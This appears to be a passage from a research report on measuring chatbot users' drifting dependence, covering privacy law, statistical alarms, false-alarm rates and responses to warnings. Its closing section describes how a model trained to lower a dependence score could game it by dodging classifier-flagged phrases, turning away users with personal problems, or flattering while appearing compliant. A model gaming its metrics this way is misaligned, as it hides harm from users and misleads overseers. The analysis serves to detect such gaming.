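OpenAI also connects conversations for safety. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces updates meant to recognise risk that emerges over time, using short factual notes that a model writes about earlier conversations. According to an OpenAI statement in Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, the company keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. NeuronFeed reports that the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 of OpenAI's own evaluations. The notes are evidence that a company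 can follow a user for a narrow purpose without keeping a permanent profile.

Growing dependence, by contrast, is rarely an emergency, and many warnings about it would be false alarms. Telling Dana's sister that Dana relies too much on a chatbot could embarrass Dana and damage the relationship the warning was meant to protect. Dana should see her own trend first, in plain terms such as "you talked about your sister on 14 days this month and 3 in March". She can then decide whether it worries her and whether to show it to anyone.

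#### A list of people who can't leave

A sales department could also use a dependence score to identify which users would accept a higher price, or who might respond to a message from their companion on the day they try to cancel. None of the studies here shows a company doing this, but companies are under commercial pressure to do so, and some chatbots already share data with advertisers.

For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded what their websites sent elsewhere. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company. Fifteen sent out the web address or identifier of the conversation, and three sent readable text from it to a Microsoft service that records what people do on a website. An identifier can let an outside company recognise the same conversation again, though it doesn't reveal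 what someone wrote. Private chat modes greatly reduced the tracking. A study of drift should respect these modes too, even though it would then miss the most sensitive conversations.

The simplest safeguard is to withhold the score from anyone who sets prices, sends notifications or sells advertising, and to delete it when the study ends. A regulator could check for misuse by creating pairs of test accounts that use a chatbot equally often, with messages that sound attached to the chatbot in one account and businesslike in the other. If the attached accounts got higher prices or more pleas to stay, the regulator could ask the company to explain the difference.

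### What the law requires and allows

The main European and Californian laws affect whether a company may check if a user is becoming more dependent over time, but they don't require it to.

In Europe, the biggest obstacle is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 prohibits companies from processing data about a person's health, including mental health, unless an exception applies. Exceptions include the person's explicit consent and scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. A dependence score could therefore be health data even if the company calls it an engagement measure. A company that calculated one for every European user under its general terms would be taking a serious legal risk, while a study of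 people who had explicitly agreed would carry much less risk. Dana could also ask for a copy of her personal data, including the score.

The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, but records that track a person over time are rarely anonymous. Anthropic's appendix cites three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board: nobody should be able to single out a person's record, link it to other information about them, or infer something specific about them. Twelve weekly yes-or-no answers can form 4,096 different patterns, so some people in a group of 10,000 could easily have a pattern that nobody else has. Publishing overall rates with enough noise added is much safer than publishing individual records without names.

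The EU's AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as someone's face or voice. If Dana uses her employer's chatbot, the ban covers a classifier that judges her mood from her tone of voice, but not one that judges it from her typed messages. The Act also prohibits exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. That might cover some uses of a dependence score to sell things, though dependence itself isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities.

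California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, partly defines a companion chatbot by its ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, but a company can meet the law's main duties by looking at one conversation at a time. It must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and, every three hours, remind users it knows are minors to take a break. From July 2027, it must also report each year how often it referred users to crisis services, without including their personal information. SB 243 doesn't prohibit tracking users over time. California's general privacy law treats health information as sensitive and lets people limit how companies use it, so users could restrict some uses of a score estimating their dependence on a chatbot, though companies generally don't need their permission first.

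New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also covers systems that remember earlier sessions. It requires only a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human.

Shi and colleagues want the law to address change over months. They propose that chatbots tell users when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support, which would require no long-term record. They also propose limits on memory in emotional conversations, and independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes along with less human contact. These last two proposals could conflict, because auditors can't follow people over time if the company can't keep records of them. A law could avoid this by limiting what the chatbot remembers while letting auditors follow a separate group of users who agree to take part.

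## Early-warning signs and how well they could work

An early-warning metric is a measurement that changes before someone comes to harm, early enough for someone to act on it. A sign that appears the day before a crisis is too late. For Dana, the metric would have had to change in April, while she still rang her sister most weeks. It would also have to work in people outside the group in which researchers discovered it.

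Research on depression shows how hard this is. One man answered questions about his mood up to ten times a day for 239 days while he came off antidepressants, and his symptoms suddenly got worse around day 127. *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes* shows that his restlessness had left its normal range on day 51, eleven weeks earlier. His ratings of feeling "down", the obvious thing to track, crossed their limit only briefly before the relapse. They didn't stay mostly above it until day 139, twelve days too late to give a clear warning.

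Restlessness predicted relapse well in a pilot study of seven patients. It rose more than two months before both relapses and didn't rise in any of the five people who stayed well. Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, tried the same method on 41 other people who were coming off antidepressants. It correctly flagged 15 of the 22 who relapsed and wrongly flagged 5 of the 19 who didn't. These results are much less impressive than the pilot's, but still useful, since 10 of the 15 correct warnings came at least a month ahead. Smit and Snippe left out 28 of the 69 people who enrolled, for reasons such as too few answers, so the method would cover fewer people in everyday use.

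### Six candidates

The studies described earlier suggest six metrics for drift.

| Candidate | Data needed | Evidence so far | Likely false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting rises while liking falls | Weekly questions about both | More common with a relationship-seeking AI and with personal topics | Fading novelty; sadness that a study is ending |
| The AI gains on friends as a confidant | The same questions about the AI and about friends | A sycophantic AI narrowed the gap within three weeks, but time with others didn't fall | A friend who moves away; good advice from the AI |
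| Personal talk takes up a growing share | Linked conversations and a classifier | Social use of chatbots predicted isolation four months later on one of two measures | Illness or bereavement; less use for work |
| The user defers to the AI as an authority | Linked conversations and a classifier | Went with more distortion in the same conversation | Role-play; sensible trust in good advice |
| Confidence rises without accuracy | Repeated questions with known answers | Happened in a short guessing game | Growing familiarity with the survey |
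| The model moves away from its default persona | Activations or regular probes | Predicted harmful replies when researchers assigned the model a role | Fiction that the user asked for |

Only the study of personal talk looked for possible harm months after the sign appeared, and it was observational and found small effects. The other studies ended within weeks or covered single conversations, so they can't show that a change in the metric comes before harm.

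A rise in wanting alongside a fall in liking would be a poor warning sign on its own. It appeared in 23% of participants in the British trial after only four weeks, which would mean 230,000 warnings among a million similar users. Kirk and colleagues also found that people who were sadder to lose the AI were keener to seek AI companionship in future, but this link between two attitudes doesn't show that either predicts later harm. Helpfulness ratings are easier to collect but would have been no use, because the relationship-seeking AI and the colder one differed by only 0.2 points out of 100, and that difference didn't change significantly over the month.

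An alarm that started counting in the second week could miss the shrinking gap between AI and friends, because in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues this change appeared early and then persisted. Participants in the same trial also rated how certain they felt after each conversation, and it is mildly reassuring that these ratings stayed flat or fell slightly over three weeks. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation about a conflict with a sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more than those who talked to a neutral AI. Dana's growing certainty about her colleague may therefore be less typical than her growing wish to confide, though neither study tested forty conversations about one grievance.

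Deference can be easy to see in the text. Sharma and colleagues found users who called Claude "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for everyday decisions and wrote things like "you know better than me". Conversations with stronger signs of deference or vulnerability generally had higher rates of distortion. The researchers take this as support for using such signs to identify risk. But they saw both in the same transcript, so deference may have preceded the distortion or been part of the same problem. They also note that adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority, and that deferring is not harmful in itself.

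### Adding up small changes

If a company measures a metric every week, the simplest alarm goes off when one week's score is far outside a person's normal range, usually three standard deviations from the average. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that this works for large, abrupt changes but ignores earlier weeks. Several slightly high scores in a row can be stronger evidence than one very high score.

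The cumulative-sum rule, which dates from 1954, adds the evidence up:

1. Use an initial period to estimate the person's average score and its standard deviation.
2. Each week, subtract that average from the new score and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the standardised deviation, z.
3. Add z to a running total and subtract a fixed allowance, k. If the total falls below zero, set it to zero.
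4. Warn when the total exceeds a threshold, h.

new total = max(0, old total + z − k)

Suppose that Dana's wish to confide in her chatbot normally averages 40 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, seven weeks might look like this:

| Week | Score | z | z − 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
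| 3 | 47 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 43 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 48 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 45 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 50 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 |

The rule gives a warning in week 7, although no single score was more than two standard deviations above normal. The allowance pulls the total down in ordinary weeks, which keeps it from rising by chance. Setting negative totals to zero stops a quiet month from cancelling out the start of a real rise.

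The best allowance is half the size of the shift one wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a lasting shift of one standard deviation. Bourazas notes that no other rule with the same false-alarm rate detects a shift of that size faster on average.

The threshold is a compromise between fast warnings and few false alarms. Tables from the software company SAS give the average time to a warning with an allowance of 0.5. The last column is a million users divided by the average number of weeks between false alarms.

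| Threshold | Weeks to catch a shift of 1 SD | Weeks to catch 0.5 SD | Weeks to catch 0.25 SD | Weeks between false alarms, per user | False alarms a week, per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 | 27 | 77 | 335 | about 3,000 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 38 | 142 | 931 | about 1,100 |
| 6 | 12.4 | 51 | 251 | 2,553 | about 400 |

At a threshold of 4, a user whose habits never change triggers a false alarm about once every six and a half years. Across about a million such users, that would be 3,000 false alarms a week, a heavy load for the people who have to answer them.

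#### Why real false alarms are more common

The table assumes that each week is independent of the last, but a bad week often follows another bad week. In an example from Bourazas, the average time between false alarms should be 200 observations, but it falls to 38 when neighbouring observations correlate at 0.5. The usual remedy is to predict each score from the previous one and apply the rule to the prediction errors.

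The table's figures also hold only if the company knows each user's true average. If it estimates Dana's average from eight weeks of scores, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.35 standard deviations (1 ÷ √8). For about one user in six, the estimate will be too low by at least that much. Those users' ordinary weeks will look like a small lasting rise, and false alarms will occur about once a year or more often. Smit and Snippe avoided this by asking five questions a day for a 28-day baseline, which few chatbot users would put up with.

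Ordinary events cause false alarms too. *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* (Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans, 2026) simulated daily mood ratings that went up after bad events and down at weekends. Rules that adjusted for both gave warnings up to 16 days earlier than a standard rule, with a similar rate of false alarms. A company could adjust for holidays, or for a bereavement the user has mentioned. It should be careful about adjusting for quarrels with friends, because if the chatbot's agreement helped cause a quarrel, the adjustment would hide part of the harm the company was looking for.

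#### Slow drift

The times in the table are for a sudden, lasting shift. Suppose instead that Dana's score rises by a quarter of a point a week, or 0.05 standard deviations, so that it takes 20 weeks to rise by one standard deviation. For the first ten weeks, the average rise is no larger than the allowance, so the total doesn't tend to grow. If we ignore random variation, the total passes 4 in week 23, compared with week nine for a sudden jump of one standard deviation.

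A smaller allowance barely helps, because slow drift produces little evidence in its early weeks. With an allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of about 6.5, which Bourazas's tables suggest would cause false alarms about as often, the warning would come in week 21. *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend* (Bissell, 1984) calculates waiting times for steady trends, since real faults often develop gradually. The free software in *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) can do the same. A company should use figures like these to describe how quickly its alarm works, because figures for sudden shifts would make the alarm seem faster than it is.

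A baseline that updates itself can make slow drift almost invisible. Suppose the company compares each week with the average of the previous eight. That average is centered four and a half weeks back, so Dana's score stays only 0.225 standard deviations above it (4.5 × 0.05), less than half the allowance. By SAS's figures, a warning would take roughly a year and a half, and by then her score would have risen by almost four standard deviations.

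A fixed baseline avoids this if the drift hasn't already begun. Participants in the restlessness study had started to reduce their medication during the baseline month, so any restlessness this caused became part of their normal range. The risk is greater with chatbots because some changes come so early, which is another reason to take the baseline before the first session, or at least before a new feature such as memory is introduced. Fixed baselines do go out of date, for instance when someone changes jobs. A company can then start a new baseline but keep the old one to measure how far the user has moved in total.

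### Why most warnings would be wrong

Harm from drift is probably rare, so most of an alarm's flags would be mistakes, as they were for the emotional reliance classifier. Suppose one user in 1,000 is affected, and the alarm catches 80% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. The table shows the results for a million users and which improvements help.

| Change to the alarm | Correct warnings | Wrong warnings | Share that are right |
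|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| It catches every affected user | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| It flags 0.1% of other users instead of 1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| A second check confirms 80% of correct warnings and 10% of wrong ones | 640 | 999 | 39% |

Reducing false warnings greatly increases the share of warnings that are correct, while catching more of the affected users hardly changes it. The most realistic way to reduce false warnings is probably to add a second check that uses different information, such as a few questions about sleep and friends after a classifier has flagged someone's conversations. If both checks are triggered by the same effusive writing style, the second will confirm the first one's mistakes.

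A check that runs every week also has many chances to raise a false alarm. The cumulative-sum rule with a threshold of 4 would wrongly flag about 14% of unaffected users over a year. Keeping that to 1% would require a threshold of about 6.7, according to a formula from Bourazas. The rule would then take around 14 weeks to catch a sudden shift of one standard deviation, by which time Dana's story would have reached June.

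Warnings from the best methods in depression research would be right much less often in a population like this. In Smit and Snippe's study, 75% of warnings were right, but more than half of the participants relapsed. If only one person in 1,000 were going to relapse, only about one in 390 of the same method's warnings would be right. For this reason, *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder* compares the accuracy of each sign with how common the transitions were, 32% for mania and 36% for depression. A sign of depression whose warnings are right 36% of the time may add nothing to what that base rate already shows.

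An alarm is more often right when the company watches only a smaller group at higher risk. If one person in ten in that group is affected, the alarm in the example above is right 90% of the time. The group might be people who talk to a companion for hours every night, or who have asked for help cutting down. But the company would then miss someone like Dana, whose use looked ordinary for months.

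### Signs of a sudden change

Some researchers have looked for a warning sign that needs no theory about what causes the harm. The sign is slower recovery from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. A ball in a bowl illustrates it. When nudged, the ball rolls back to the bottom. As the bowl gets shallower, the same nudge sends the ball further and it takes longer to return, until a small push sends it over the edge.

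Before a sudden change, a person's moods should swing more widely (rising variance) and last longer (rising autocorrelation, meaning that each mood rating is more like the one before). If a quarrel with her sister used to bother Dana for an evening and a similar one now upsets her badly for three days, she may be getting closer to a sudden change.

The first evidence within one person came from the man who was coming off antidepressants. Marieke Wichers and colleagues found that the autocorrelation in his moods was higher before his relapse. But *Detecting long-lived autodependency changes in a multivariate system via change point detection* notes that they combined all his moods into one score and looked for a trend on a graph, without testing whether the trend was statistically significant.

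Larger studies were disappointing. Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024), in *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*, reviewed nine of them. The table shows how often autocorrelation rose in four that used a similar method. Where it gives a range, the result varied with the measure or settings used.

| Participants | Signal before a change in symptoms | Signal in people without such a change |
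|---|---|---|
| 122 young adults at risk | 24–30% | 24–30% |
| 43 adults in remission from depression | 37–42% | 6–22% |
| 41 adults with depression | 44% | 27% |
| 20 adults with bipolar disorder | 25–36% | 16–25% |

Among the young adults, the signal appeared about as often in people whose mental health stayed the same as in people whose mental health was about to change, so it didn't help predict changes. It worked better among adults in remission but still missed most relapses. These studies are small, and some included fewer than ten people who relapsed or recovered, so the percentages are rough.

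A later study, *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal* (Smit, Helmich and colleagues, 2025), followed 37 people coming off antidepressants and collected an average of 524 answers from each. Rising variance or autocorrelation preceded a relapse in 32.9% of participants. People who relapsed had more than three times as many significant signals as those who stayed well, so the signals are probably related to relapse. But a simpler method worked better. The study by Smit and Snippe, which used the same schedule of questions, caught 68% of relapses by checking whether people had become more restless on average.

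#### Why it suits drift badly

Even in theory, critical slowing down precedes only some kinds of change. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* explains that a person must start from a stable state that gradually becomes less stable. Helmich and colleagues add that no signal should appear if the person's usual state moves gradually without becoming unstable, or if a large shock causes the change. The gradual case describes most drift well. For example, Dana's usual number of calls to her sister could decline from four a week to two without anything about her becoming less stable.

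The signal could be more relevant to a sudden break with reality, but Chandra and colleagues' model of delusional spirals gives little reason to expect it there either, because the user in the model has no stable state of doubt to lose.

The signals have been unreliable in other fields as well. Helmich and colleagues cite an analysis of 126 ecosystems in which the signals preceded only 13% of sudden changes. Simulations in *Anticipating critical transitions in psychological systems using early warning signals* (Dablander, Pichler and colleagues, 2022) showed that whether the signals appear depends strongly on the particular system, and that they are very sensitive to noise. People who rate their moods for months also tend to use less of the scale, which lowers the variance when it's supposed to rise.

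All nine studies in the review concerned mental health, and none was about AI use. The chatbot trials described earlier couldn't have tested the idea properly, because even the British one collected only about 20 daily ratings per person. Donated chat histories are more promising because they can contain hundreds of sessions, and a classifier could score each message for distress. Researchers could then check whether distress lasted longer in the weeks before a known crisis than in similar weeks when no crisis followed. They would have to include people who never had a crisis in order to count false alarms.

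### What to do after a warning

A company that gets a warning about a user can show her a notice, change how the model behaves or involve another person. *Significant Other AI* (Park, 2026) proposes a companion that would do some of each. One part of the system would track how often, how intensely and how exclusively someone uses it, remind her that it isn't human, and refer her to human support when necessary. The paper offers a design without data. Another part of the system would message users unprompted when it predicted a difficult time, which could make things worse for someone who is already dependent.

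Psychologists have already linked alarms like these to real-time help, according to Schreuder and colleagues. The chatbot trials described earlier tested related steps, but mostly on people no alarm had flagged.

**A notice.** The studies of AI literacy warnings and donated chat histories suggest that people take such information seriously, but they do not suggest that people use the chatbot differently a month later. A notice could also suggest a break. Taking a break reduced loneliness in the American experiment, but the participants had volunteered and were paid to stop.

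The British and American trials show that people become less attached to an AI that is less friendly or less sycophantic from the start. Changing the AI's manner partway through is different, because Dana might experience it as a rejection, like the users who grieved when an update altered their companion. And if the chatbot was effusive to begin with, making it less warm could increase her attachment, as the British dose results suggest.

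Users may also undo the change by switching to a more agreeable chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people were more likely than the others to say that the AI they chose understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company that makes its chatbot more candid for flagged users should tell them about the change, since some will otherwise switch.

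**Contact with a person.** The Canadian experiment with new students suggests that arranging ordinary company for someone may help more than referring them to a helpline, at least if they aren't severely lonely. Involving a friend or relative without asking the user first is much riskier, for the reasons given in the privacy discussion.

#### The cost of a false alarm

With 800 correct warnings and 9,990 wrong ones, responding to a warning has to help an affected user about 12 times as much as it hurts an unaffected one for the total benefit to match the total harm. An unobtrusive line in a monthly summary might meet that threshold, but cutting off a feature or contacting a relative almost certainly wouldn't.

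False alarms can also do harm. A housebound person who gets real comfort from a chatbot may feel ashamed and give it up without finding a replacement. Others may start to hide what they feel, which would make later warnings less accurate. Describing only what changed is safer than telling users they are becoming dependent, because the description is still true when the alarm is false.

The best way to learn whether a notice helps is to send it to a random half of the people flagged and compare the two halves later. People at risk of suicide should get help immediately and stay out of the experiment. The half without a notice would also show how many flagged people go on to have problems, which is the only direct measure of the alarm's accuracy.

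Wrong warnings make such a trial hard. Suppose the notice improves affected users' wellbeing by 0.5 standard deviations and does nothing for the rest. If about 7% of flagged people are affected, the average improvement is only 0.037. By the formula used earlier, the trial would need about 11,400 people per group, in total more than twice as many as the alarm would flag among a million users. After the second check in the table above, 39% are affected and the average improvement is 0.195. The trial would then need about 410 people per group, and 1,639 people would be available.

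### When the provider optimises the metric

Once a company rewards its staff for lowering a dependence score, or trains a model to lower it, the score may fall while dependence stays the same. If the classifier counts messages such as "I need you", the model could learn to change the subject whenever a user is about to write one. If the metric is the share of personal talk, the easiest way to lower it is to turn away people who want to discuss problems such as a divorce. A model could also encourage users in every reply to see their friends, while remaining the one they confide in. Distance from the default persona can fail in the same way, because a model can still flatter users when activation capping holds it near the Assistant end of the axis.

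Existing training signals show that a sensible target can miss harm. In the British trial, users' immediate ratings overstated the lasting appeal of the relationship-seeking AI. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Developers had explicitly trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On invented prompts, it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to distort the user's beliefs or choices, and it didn't reliably discourage such replies. A company that added a dependence score to this kind of training might get a model that scored well on both measures and still did harm.

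A company can keep some measures out of training to check whether the ones it trains on still work. It might train against a classifier's score while an outside auditor asks a random sample of consenting users how hard it would be to stop using the AI and how often they see friends. If the classifier flags half as many conversations after an update but the survey answers don't change, the model has probably learned to avoid the phrases that the classifier detects. The company should then stop using the score as a warning until someone has checked again that it reflects what is happening in users' lives.
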